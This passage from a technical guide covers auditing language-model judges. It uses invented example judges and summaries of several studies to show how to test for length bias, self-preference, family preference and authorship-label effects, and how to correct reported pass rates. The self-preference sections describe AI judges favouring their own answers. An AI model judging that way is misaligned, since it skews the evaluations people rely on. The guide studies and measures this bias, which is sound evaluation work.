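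Judge C's gap takes few labels to detect, but smaller gaps take many more. These figures give an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, if the errors are independent:

| False-pass rates, long and short | Bad answers needed in each slice |
|---|---|
| 45% and 15% | 33 |
| 40% and 20% | 79 |
| 35% and 25% | 326 |
| 32.5% and 27.5% | about 1,300 |

A clear gap in both rates can arise without a length preference if the long answers are better throughout, with the bad ones closer to being right and the good ones more complete. Padding the same bad answers and judging them again rules out this explanation, and it takes fewer labels because each answer is compared with itself. If padding changes 12% of the verdicts from fail to pass and 2% from pass to fail, about 110 bad answers are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point rise in the pass rate.

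## Testing for self-preference

A tester can pad an answer or swap the order of two answers, but usually can't change who wrote an answer without changing the answer itself. So when a judge picks its own answer over a rival's, its answer may be better, the judge may be unable to tell which is better, or the judge may favor itself.

Suppose three invented judges each compare 100 of their own answers with a rival's, and each picks its own answer 50 times.

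| Invented judge | Pairs in which its own answer is better | Picks its own answer when better | Picks its own answer when worse | Picks another model's answer when worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Coin-flipper | 20 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Self-favoring | 20 | 100% | 37.5% | 0% |

Gold labels rule out the first explanation by showing that the accurate judge picks its own answer exactly as often as it should, while the other two do so 30 times too often. The last column distinguishes those two by showing what happens when another model's worse answer replaces the judge's own worse answer. The coin-flipper picks the replacement as often as it picked its own answer, but the self-favoring judge never picks it.

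### Subtracting the quality of the answer

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the first of these steps. Its DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer, minus the share in which the gold judgments pick that answer. The gold judgments combine the votes of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and agreed with human annotators 74% of the time in a check on 100 comparisons.

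The correction can make a large difference. On AlpacaEval, QwQ-32B picked its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B's 93.0% of the time, and QwQ's answers won 92.4% of the time under the gold judgments. Its DBG score is therefore only 0.6 points, although the raw rate looks like extreme self-preference. Against the same rival, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers 52.3% of the time, while the gold figure was 54.5%, so it slightly underrated its own answers.

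The DBG score doesn't remove weak discrimination, though. Chen and colleagues start from a model in which the judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the quality gap, b is the bias and σ is the logistic function. The DBG score is then the average of

σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

which is zero when b is zero. This assumes that an unbiased judge responds to quality as strongly as the gold judges do. A weaker judge would follow σ(kδ + b), with k below 1. If k and b are both zero, the judge is a coin-flipper, and its DBG score is 0.5 − w, where w is the share of comparisons its answers deserve to win. A coin-flipper whose answers deserve to win 10% of the time therefore scores +40 points, and one whose answers deserve to win 80% of the time scores −30.

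Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B. A judge that picked at random would get the same score if its own answers were better about 8% of the time, which is plausible against a model 140 times as large.

The same problem affects a test of whether writing style causes self-preference. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in an "attractive" style, Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Style may well have been a cause. But if the rewriting also narrowed the quality gap between the answers, w would have moved closer to 0.5, and the score of a judge choosing at random would have fallen too.

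### Substituting another model's worse answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, take the second step. They first split self-preference in two. Legitimate self-preference is the average probability that a judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better, and illegitimate self-preference is the same probability when it is worse. These are H and F for the judge's own answers. If a share a of its answers is better than the rival's, then

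excess votes for itself = (1 − a) × illegitimate − a × (1 − legitimate)

The first term measures how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and the second measures how often it rejects its own answer when that answer is better. For the coin-flipper above, the difference is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.30.

Only the first term can reveal unearned favor, but a high illegitimate rate is as ambiguous as any other false-pass rate. Roytburg and colleagues therefore add a control:

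1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference model's.
2. Find other models whose answers to that question are also worse than the reference answer.
3. Have the judge compare the reference answer with its own answer and, separately, with each substitute, using both orders.
4. Subtract the average probability of a vote for the substitutes from the probability of a vote for the judge's own answer.
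5. Average these differences over all the questions, and use a paired t-test to check whether the result is above zero.

The test changes only the worse answer and keeps the question, the judge and the reference answer the same. If the judge votes for its own worse answer with probability 0.45, and for two substitutes with probabilities 0.30 and 0.40, the difference between 0.45 and the substitutes' average of 0.35 is 0.10.

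Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies, covering 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. The tasks included math, code, exam questions, reading comprehension, translation and news summaries. Labels came from answer keys or program tests where possible, and from other language models for the more subjective tasks. The judges were mainly Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, so the results are for older models.

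In the table, the votes for substitutes are the published vote share for the judge's own answers minus the published difference.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answers | Votes for substitutes | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
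| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | QuALITY (reading) | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| GPT-4 | CNN news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B was indeed choosing at random. It voted for its own worse answers more often than any of the other seven judges tested on AlpacaEval, but it voted for other models' worse answers just as often. Qwen2.5-32B voted for its own worse answers least often of the eight, yet it had the second-largest difference between the two rates. Gemma-2-9B had the largest difference, voting for its own worse answers more than twice as often as for other models' worse answers.

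The negative differences are harder to interpret. A substitute has to be worse than the reference answer, but it may still be better than the judge's own answer. GPT-4's substitutes came from newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-4 preferred them two-thirds of the time to the summaries GPT-5 had labeled better. Either GPT-4 disagreed with GPT-5's labels or it couldn't judge these summaries well. The −17.8 is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 is biased against itself. Across the whole study, the substitutes' win rates were similar to the judges' (a correlation of 0.85), so badly matched substitutes may be less of a problem elsewhere.

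A judge might also favor its own wrong answer because it repeats the same mistake when judging, in which case it would favor that answer whoever wrote it. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. On math, code and exam questions, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B still favored their own versions by 13 and 12 points. Shared mistakes therefore don't seem to explain all of the self-preference, though the exact sizes are uncertain because the averages reported with this check don't match the main results.

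### What the 89.6% figure measures

The paper's abstract and introduction give almost opposite explanations of its best-known number, 89.6%. According to the abstract, the results that remain statistically significant cover 89.6% of the total self-preference. According to the introduction, uncertainty in the judges' evaluations accounts for an average of 89.6% of it.

The results support the introduction's version. For each judge and task, the paper calculates the percentage by which the difference is smaller than the original vote share. For Qwen2.5-7B on AlpacaEval, the reduction is (37.6 − 4.9)/37.6, or 87%. The simple average over the 50 results outside news summarization is 89.6%. Including the four news results would raise it to 93.5%.

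This doesn't mean that 89.6% of the bias was spurious, because the original figure is a vote share, not a measure of bias. A judge that picks at random starts at 50% with no bias. Negative differences also count as reductions of more than 100%, such as 167% for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

The difference in percentage points is easier to interpret. Over the same 50 results, the judges gave an average of 38.8% of the vote to their own worse answers and 34.0% to the substitutes, a gap of 4.8 points. Of all 54 results, 28 were significantly above zero and 21 were zero or negative.

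The number of significant results may be too high because the examples aren't all independent. The AlpacaEval data came from 500 instructions, but the test of Qwen2.5-0.5B against a single rival lists 1,476 examples, so some instructions must appear more than once. Some math results have too little data. Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point difference on MATH-500 comes from only 20 examples.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

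*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids human gold labels by looking for answers that are equally good. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval instructions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers to the same instruction counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good answers from the others, in both orders. Let ρ be the share of these pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times. The baseline uses pairs of equally good answers by other models. It names one answer in each pair as the target and measures how often the judge picks the target both times. The bias score is

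β = ρ − baseline

A positive β is meant to show that a judge favors itself, and a negative one that it favors others.

A judge that follows position or chooses at random could also have a β near zero, so Yang and colleagues check discrimination separately. They give each judge 100 pairs whose scores differ by at least 2.5 points and record the share it gets right. The two measures define four classes:

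- "Objective judges" get at least 80% right and have a β between −0.08 and 0.08.
- "Machiavellian judges" get at least 80% right and have a β above 0.08.
- "Blindly biased judges" get at least 80% right and have a β below −0.08.
- "Incompetent randomizers" get less than 80% right, whatever their β.

The study put three models in the first class, six in the second, four in the third and seven in the last. Here are five of them:

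| Judge | Right on high-contrast pairs | ρ | Baseline | β | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 87% | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 | Machiavellian |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 82% | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 | Objective |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51% | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 | Incompetent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 0.020 | 0.080 | −0.060 | Incompetent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | Blindly biased |

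Llama-3.2-3B's β is closest to zero, but this is not evidence of fairness, because the model almost never made the same choice after the order of the answers was swapped. It picked its own answer in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs.

**Are the answers equally good?** The two scoring models' ratings correlated at only 0.66. Their scores for the same answer differed by a median of 0.38 points, more than the 0.25 allowed between "equal" answers. Three human experts sorted a deliberately difficult set of answers into groups of equal quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs.

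Errors in the scores could produce a false β. Suppose one model's answers average 8.5 and another's average 7, and an answer from each scores 8. The first answer is probably better than its score, and the second is probably worse. If the scoring models' errors are independent, a correlation of 0.66 gives their average a reliability of about 0.80. The stronger model's answer would then be better by about (1 − 0.80) × 1.5, or 0.3 points, despite the equal scores. This could inflate β for a strong model like LongCat, but it can't explain Claude's negative β, because Claude's answers also scored well.

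Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis for LongCat and Claude with the allowed gap set to values from 0 to 0.75, and the results barely changed. But every version used the same scores, so the check can't detect errors in those scores.

Subtracting the baseline, as Yang and colleagues define it, can't remove general preferences for length or style, although they argue that it does. Every pair of outside answers appears twice, once with each answer as the target. If the judge picks the same answer in both orders, exactly one of these two entries counts. The baseline therefore equals half the share of outside pairs with order-stable verdicts, regardless of which qualities the judge prefers.

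A judge that always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one would pick its own answer both times in every pair, so ρ would be 1, the baseline 0.5 and β +0.5. But it would favor an equally long answer from any other model just as much. Similarly, Claude would have a negative β if it preferred answers longer than those it tends to write.

(The study reports about 900 baseline pairs for most judges, far fewer than the definition implies, so it apparently used a sample. If it chose the targets at random, the baseline would still be about half the share of stable verdicts.)

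The baseline adjusts for how often a judge's verdict stays the same after a swap, but β is still hard to compare between judges. If verdicts on a judge's own answers are as stable as those on outside answers, the judge's own answer wins a share ρ/(2 × baseline) of the stable verdicts. This share is 85% for LongCat, 23% for Claude and 13% for Llama-3.1-8B. By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B leans against its own answers more strongly than Claude does, but its β is much closer to zero because so few of its verdicts are stable.

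The classes may not be reliable. Gemma-3-12B got 78 of 100 pairs right and Gemma-3-27B got 81, a difference smaller than the margin of error of about 8 points on each score. Their β values were also similar (+0.181 and +0.152). Yet Gemma-3-12B is classed as an incompetent randomizer, although its score is far above chance, and Gemma-3-27B is classed as a Machiavellian judge.

DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking got only 55% and 51% right, which is surprising for capable models. The prompt required a single letter with no explanation, which may not have suited these reasoning models. The high-contrast test also includes only large quality gaps.

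### Keeping the answer and changing the judge

Another way to control for answer quality is to compare several judges' verdicts on the same answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote each one. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, and included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

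On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven ranked it, and all eight models showed this pattern. In a second test, with simulated conversations between doctors and patients, the average difference was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

An answer's quality is the same for every judge, but some judges may discriminate better than others. Suppose no model favors itself. Four strong models write answers that deserve an average rank of 2.5, and four weak models write answers that deserve 6.5. The strong models rank everything correctly. The weak models' rankings fall halfway toward the middle, so they give the two sets of answers average ranks of 3.5 and 5.5.

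| Answer written by | Average rank from its own model | Average rank from the other seven | Apparent self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 2.5 | 3.07 | +0.57 |
| Weak model | 5.5 | 6.07 | +0.57 |

Every model appears to favor itself by more than half a place, only because the better writers are also the better judges. The real models probably differ less in skill than the invented ones, and 1.22 is about twice the effect in the example, so weak discrimination is unlikely to explain the whole result for the doctors' questions. But the smaller differences in the simulated conversations are about the same size as the effect in the example. Ansari and colleagues could separate the explanations by having each judge rank answers with known errors.

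The size of the effect also varies between studies. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared judges in a similar way and found only small preferences. One of its judges, Qwen 72B, favored its own family's feedback 2.78 points less than the other judges did.

### Preference for the same model family

Excluding a judge's own answers may not be enough if the judge also favors related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments.

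Awuni and colleagues take one family's answers and compare the support they get from their own family's judge with the support they get from the other judges. Measuring how much more support a judge gives its own family than the others would mostly show which family writes the best answers, since that measure had a 0.95 correlation with estimated answer quality. In the table, a win in both orders counts as 100% support and a split as 50%.

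| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Corrected preference, points | Obvious measure, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

On the obvious measure, Qwen seems strongly biased and Yi seems fair. After the correction, their preferences are the same size.

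The correction assumes that the judges discriminate equally well. If Yi's judge ignored quality, it would give every family 50%, which is almost exactly what it gave its own. Weak discrimination could therefore explain all of Yi's result, but it can't fully explain Gemma's, because Gemma's judge gave its own family more than 50% while the other judges gave that family less.

Adding human judgments of quality to the analysis didn't reduce the same-family effect, but adding a measure of familiarity did. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge, using the probability the judge assigned to each token (a word or part of a word). Tokens in same-family answers were, on average, about twice as probable as those in other answers. Controlling for predictability cut the same-family effect by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 on the log-odds scale. This doesn't establish that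 familiarity caused the preference, since something else may make these answers both more predictable and more appealing to the judge.

Roytburg and colleagues' test could also miss self-preference if a judge favors substitutes from its own family. They repeated the analysis without such substitutes, and the results hardly changed.

### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

In the studies so far, the judges gave their main verdicts without being told who wrote the answers. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested what happens when the prompt identifies an answer as the judge's own. To remove differences in writing style, they had ten models choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality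 and coherence.

Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After adjusting for selection quality and judge severity, the average self-preference was 0.181 points. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave nearly everything similar scores. Without them, the estimate fell to 0.003, probably because judges that barely distinguish between selections overrate their own if those are below average. Judges that lean in opposite directions can still average near zero, and a separate analysis of all ten judges found large differences between them.

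In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own selections with others that the judge had scored almost equally. They described each selection as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely.

| Who made the selection | Average score when labeled as the judge's own | Average score when labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
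| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, regardless of who had made the selection. The true source made almost no difference, but this does not prove that the judges lack self-preference without labels, because Chae and colleagues matched the selections using each judge's own earlier scores. Any self-preference in those scores would already have affected the matching.

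Compared with their unlabeled scores, six of the ten judges scored selections higher when labeled as their own and lower when labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised scores for selections labeled as their own but did not clearly lower the others. GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for selections labeled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but more for selections labeled as another model's.

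The effect also appeared with ordinary text, but it was smaller and less consistent. When the same ten models judged research proposals on a 10-point scale, labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

Real model names may have a different effect from the label "your own". When Ansari and colleagues showed the names of all eight models, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.094 places. A name may carry a reputation, and a model may not recognize its own name. The label test should therefore use the same wording about authorship that the judge will see in practice. The test needs no gold labels because the same answer appears under both authorship labels, so its quality can't explain a change in the score.

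## Reading the audit together and choosing a remedy

An audit measures a judge's H and F against gold labels, overall and within each slice, and records which verdicts change after a swap, added padding or a new authorship label. A checker can usually identify the fault from these results together, but not from any one of them.

| Pattern of results | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| High d′, c well below zero, similar rates in every slice | Sharp and lenient, like judge A | Raise the threshold, or correct the reported pass rate |
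| Low d′ in every slice, c near zero, flips split evenly between the slots | Weak and neutral, like judge B | Use a better judge, narrower questions or labeled examples |
| Good d′ within slices, but H and F both higher in one of them, or flips that mostly favor one slot | Feature-biased, like judge C | Remove the feature, average over it or set a threshold for each slice |
| Low d′ within slices, and H and F both higher in one of them | Weak and biased | Replace the judge, then repeat the bias tests |
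| No significant fault, but wide intervals | Unknown, because the test was too small | Collect more labels where the interval is widest |

It's best to check for feature bias first, because it can make a good judge look weak, as in the earlier example of a judge that scored long answers three points higher. Discrimination comes next, and the threshold comes last because replacing the judge or rewriting its prompt will probably change it.

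A judge can also be both weak and lenient, like the typical judge in Jain and colleagues' study. Raising its threshold would mostly exchange false passes for false rejections, so the weakness needs attention first.

Some faults need correcting only for certain uses. Judge A's leniency doesn't change the order of two models, so it needs no correction if the scores are only used for ranking. It does need correction if a model must reach a fixed score to be released, because leniency can raise a model that should fail above the threshold.

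### Which tests to run first

The swap test, reruns and the authorship-label test need no gold labels, so they should come first when labels are scarce. Padding unlabeled answers also helps, because empty padding shouldn't raise the pass rate. These tests can reveal bias, but a judge can do well on all of them and still be unable to tell good answers from bad ones.

By the earlier calculations, about 100 labels are enough for a first look at the rest. Detecting a gap as large as judge C's takes 33 long bad answers and 33 short bad answers, and telling A from B takes 30 good answers. The 66 bad answers are also enough to estimate the overall F to within about 11 points, but finding them may be the hard part. If only 7.5% of answers are bad, as in Jain and colleagues' data, a random sample would need about 880 answers to include 66 bad ones, so a checker with few labels will probably have to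 make some bad answers by altering good ones.

If F is around 0.30, the margin of error on the gap between two slices of 33 is about 22 points. A test this small therefore can't rule out a large gap, even when the judge's measured gap isn't significant.

Usami and colleagues deal with this by requiring evidence that a fault is rare. In their identical-answer test, the upper 95% bound on the rate of false preferences must be below 5%. The judge gpt-oss-120b preferred one of two identical answers in 2 of 102 tries (2%), but the upper bound was 6%, so they neither certified the judge nor called it faulty. To meet this standard, a judge needs 59 tries if it shows no false preferences and 124 if it shows two.

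A judge can also pass a large test while doing poorly on one type of question. Under a strict prompt, Qwen3.5-35B met both of their standards on 485 questions, picking the better answer in 80% of calls. On the questions about following precise instructions, it picked the better answer in only 58 of 154 calls (38%).

### Are strong judges less biased?

On some tests, stronger judges are also less biased. Yang, Hou and Yang compared four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four releases of MiniMax-M2. They used LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to make the worse answer look appealing. The more accurate judges flipped their verdicts less often when the answers were swapped, with a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and flip rate. Qwen3-1.7B flipped on 32.0% of pairs, while the MiniMax judges flipped on 11.7% to 14.7%. The stronger judges were also less sensitive to padding.

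Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic. When a judge always picks a winner, every flip includes one wrong verdict, so a judge that is right 90% of the time can flip on at most 20% of pairs. The panel also had only two model families, and the correlation comes from one dataset. MiniMax-M2.7, the most accurate judge on another dataset in the study, still changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the answer order was swapped.

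Self-preference doesn't follow the same pattern. According to Soumik's summary of a separate study by Yang, Hu and colleagues, it was not strongly correlated with a judge's capability. Most of the judges that discriminated well in that study still favored either their own answers or other models'.

The two findings are compatible. Accuracy limits how much bias a judge can show on pairs with a right answer, but Yang, Hu and colleagues measured self-preference on pairs they considered equally good. Neither choice is wrong on those pairs, so a judge could have perfect accuracy and still choose its own answer every time the two are equal. Similarly, in Soumik's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro always picked the complete answer over the truncated one but strongly preferred markdown when the content was the same. Strong judges therefore need bias tests too, especially on close pairs.

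### Moving the threshold

The safest way to move a threshold is to change the cutoff on a score the judge already returns. This doesn't change the evidence, so it can't harm discrimination. If the judge is an open-weight model that answers "pass" or "fail", a developer can use the probabilities of the two words as a score. If no score is available, the developer has to change the prompt or the settings, which may also change the evidence.

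Usami and colleagues tried a stricter prompt that told Qwen2.5-32B to pick a winner only if one answer had a material advantage. Its rate of false preferences between equally good answers fell from 25.8% to zero. But it also declared many ties when one answer met one more requirement than the other, so its rate of correct choices in those cases fell from 94% to 50%.

A higher threshold alone could produce these numbers. Suppose the judge picks a winner when the evidence favors either answer by more than k standard deviations. A false-preference rate of 25.8% implies that k is 1.13, and a success rate of 94% then implies that the better answer leads by 2.69 standard deviations on average. Raising k to 2.69 would cut the success rate to 50% and the false-preference rate to 0.7%. But a somewhat smaller lead would also fit the numbers, and Usami and colleagues caution that they can't tell from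 their data whether discrimination stayed the same.

The strict prompt may not be worth using. On the 102 benchmark questions described earlier, it roughly halved Qwen2.5-32B's wrong choices but led to far more ties. If its one unusable verdict is counted as a wrong choice, the strict prompt is better only when a tie is less than about 27% as bad as a wrong choice.

The same instruction affected other judges differently. With the strict prompt, Qwen3.6-35B made more wrong choices (28 instead of 23) and more ties (14 instead of 3), so the prompt made it worse no matter how wrong choices are weighed against ties. For gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.8, correct choices fell by only five and two, respectively, out of 204.

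**Temperature** is a poor way to adjust a threshold. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli had three models answer 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. The evidence was the probability a model assigned to its own answer. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, c moved from about −2.9 to −1.4, but AUROC also rose by 0.071 to 0.146. AUROC would have stayed the same if temperature had moved only the threshold.

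AUROC rose because raising the temperature changed the answers and spread out their probabilities, which made right and wrong answers easier to separate. The increase didn't mean higher accuracy, since Llama-3-Base's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

This result may not carry over to judges, because they grade answers that someone else has already written. For a judge that replies with a single word, raising the temperature pulls its chance of passing each answer toward 50%. At a temperature of 2, a 90% chance becomes 75% and a 10% chance becomes 25%. This adds random error without making the judge consistently stricter or more lenient.

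**Answer order and base rates.** In the main part of Laubrock's study, six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Laubrock varied the order of the two options in the prompt and the stated share of AI-written texts.

Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the threshold toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. On average, c moved by 1.19, while d′ changed by 0.14 in no consistent direction. Reversing the two options moved c by 0.78 and d′ by 0.16. In one extreme case, the OLMo 2 base model labeled 89% of the chat messages "AI" with one order and none with the other.

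So a prompt can move the threshold with little effect on discrimination, but the size of the move is hard to predict. An ideal observer told that the share of AI texts had risen from 20% to 80% would add ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds of "AI" for every text. The base models added between 6% and 51% of that amount, while five of the six post-trained models added 1.3 to 3.9 times as much. For the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, naming the human share first cut the shift from 10.65 to 5.61. Anyone who changes a judge's prompt should measure H and F again.

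### Voting

Voting reduces random errors but reinforces errors that a judge makes in most runs, because it makes the judge's most common verdict on each answer more likely to be the final one. If a judge passes a particular bad answer in 70% of runs, the majority of five runs will pass it 84% of the time.

Yang, Hou and Yang show that taking a majority vote over repeated samples can help very little. When they sampled Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar at a temperature of 0.7, one vote was right 46.3% of the time, the majority of three 47.5% and the majority of five 48.2%. The MiniMax judges' errors were less correlated, at 0.66 to 0.71, but five of their votes were still equivalent to only about 1.3 independent ones.

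They also tried to predict the accuracy of such juries. Predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, another set of comparisons. They then let the chance of a correct verdict vary from pair to pair, by an amount that depended on the measured correlation. This cut the typical error to 0.8 and 0.4 points, respectively.

Mixing different models didn't make the errors independent either. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Gold labels are still useful here, since two judges may agree often because both are accurate.

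Majority voting can make a lenient judge worse. If a judge has a 75% chance of passing any bad answer, the majority of five independent votes will pass it 90% of the time. In Jain and colleagues' study, a majority of 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

Their four-vote rule, described earlier, raised this to 30.9%, mostly by moving the threshold. It estimated each model's share of valid feedback to within 2.8 points, partly because most of the feedback was valid. With 92.5% valid feedback, the rule's false rejections nearly cancel its false passes, and the pass rate is only about one point too high. If half of the feedback were valid, the same error rates would make the pass rate 32 points too high.

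Yang, Hou and Yang also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts. Qwen3-4B and the stronger GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7% accuracy on LLMBar, slightly below the 90.0% that GLM-5.1 scored alone. The debate software counted unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for answer A and did not record how often this happened.

### Correcting the reported pass rate

If the goal is to estimate how many of a model's answers are good, a checker can leave the verdicts alone and correct the total. As shown earlier, if a share θ of the answers is good, the expected pass rate is F + Jθ, where J is H − F. Subtracting F and dividing by J gives

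θ = (pass rate − F) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges, estimating H and F from a labeled sample.

Judge B passes 54% of model X's answers, so the formula gives (0.54 − 0.30)/0.40, or 0.60, which is the true share. The results for judge C are very different:

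| | Model X | Model Y | Y's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of good answers | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| Judge B, raw | 0.54 | 0.56 | +0.02 |
| Judge B, corrected | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| Judge C, raw | 0.76 | 0.59 | −0.17 |
| Judge C, corrected with pooled rates | 0.77 | 0.49 | −0.28 |
| Judge C, corrected by length | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 |

With C's pooled rates (F = 0.30 and H = 0.90), the correction makes the comparison worse because it divides the measured gap by J (0.60), which enlarges the part of the gap that comes from length bias.

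The formula assumes that H and F are the same for the labeled sample and the answers being scored. It allows the share of good answers to differ between the two, but here the mix of lengths also differs, because X's answers are all long and Y's are all short, while half of the labeled sample is long.

To fix this, the checker uses the rates for the right slice. For X, this gives (0.762 − 0.45)/0.52 = 0.60, and for Y, (0.592 − 0.15)/0.68 = 0.65. If a model writes both long and short answers, the checker corrects each slice separately and averages the results, weighted by the model's own mix of the two. Lee and colleagues discuss a similar extension that lets the error rates depend on features such as length.

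Slicing only works for features someone has identified. In Li's coding study, judges passed more of the failed fixes from stronger agents, and no simple feature explained the difference. The safest check is to label some answers from each of the models being compared. An impossible result is also a warning sign. For example, if only 20% of Y's answers were good, C would pass 28.6% of Y's answers, and the pooled correction would give a negative share of good answers.

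Another popular correction, prediction-powered inference, fails more easily. It takes the average difference between the gold labels and the verdicts in the labeled sample and adds it to the pass rate. If half of the labeled sample is good, judge B passes exactly half of it, so the average difference is zero and X's score would stay at 0.54. Lee and colleagues show that this kind of bias arises whenever the share of good answers differs between the two sets, unless the judge is perfect.

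**How many labels the correction needs.** Lee and colleagues also derive the approximate variance of the corrected estimate. With p for the pass rate, n for the number of judged answers, and m₀ and m₁ for the numbers of labeled bad and good answers, it is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²F(1 − F)/m₀ + θ²H(1 − H)/m₁] / (H − F)²

Suppose there are 1,000 judged answers from X and 200 labeled answers, 100 bad and 100 good. The margin of error is about 7 points with judge A but 18 with judge B. Labeling 200 of X's own answers and ignoring the judge would also give a margin of 7 points. Judging an unlimited number of answers would reduce the margins only to about 6 points for A and 16 for B.

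A weak judge can therefore require more labels than it saves. For a judge that is neither lenient nor strict, the formula beats direct labeling only if J is above about 0.71, and even then only for some values of θ. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons, and none was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, which was easier for it. The same labels can be reused for later models if the judge's error rates don't change.

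In another Chatbot Arena test, they labeled 10% of the comparisons and used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate six models' win rates. The correction brought the average bias close to zero, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to distinguish models with similar win rates.

Jain and colleagues reduced the labeling needed by combining many judges. Each of their 14 judges checked feedback from 14 models, which gave 196 pass rates. From these they estimated 42 unknowns: each model's share of valid feedback and each judge's H and F. When they anchored the estimates with labels for five of the models, the largest error was 1.2 points. But the method also assumes that a judge's H and F are the same for every model.

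### Removing a bias

The most reliable remedy for a judge's feature bias is to remove the feature. A developer can convert every answer to plain text before judging, average the verdicts over both answer orders, or use a judge from an unrelated model family. Length is harder to remove without changing the content, so it usually needs separate thresholds or a correction by slice.

Debiasing prompts are easier to add, but their effects vary. Soumik tested nine strategies on five judges. The best one prompted the judge for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, ran each pair in both orders, and counted differing verdicts as a tie. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, it raised agreement with human labels by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.3-70B gained 4.5 points, which was not significant after correcting for the number of tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro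 and GPT-4o gained less.

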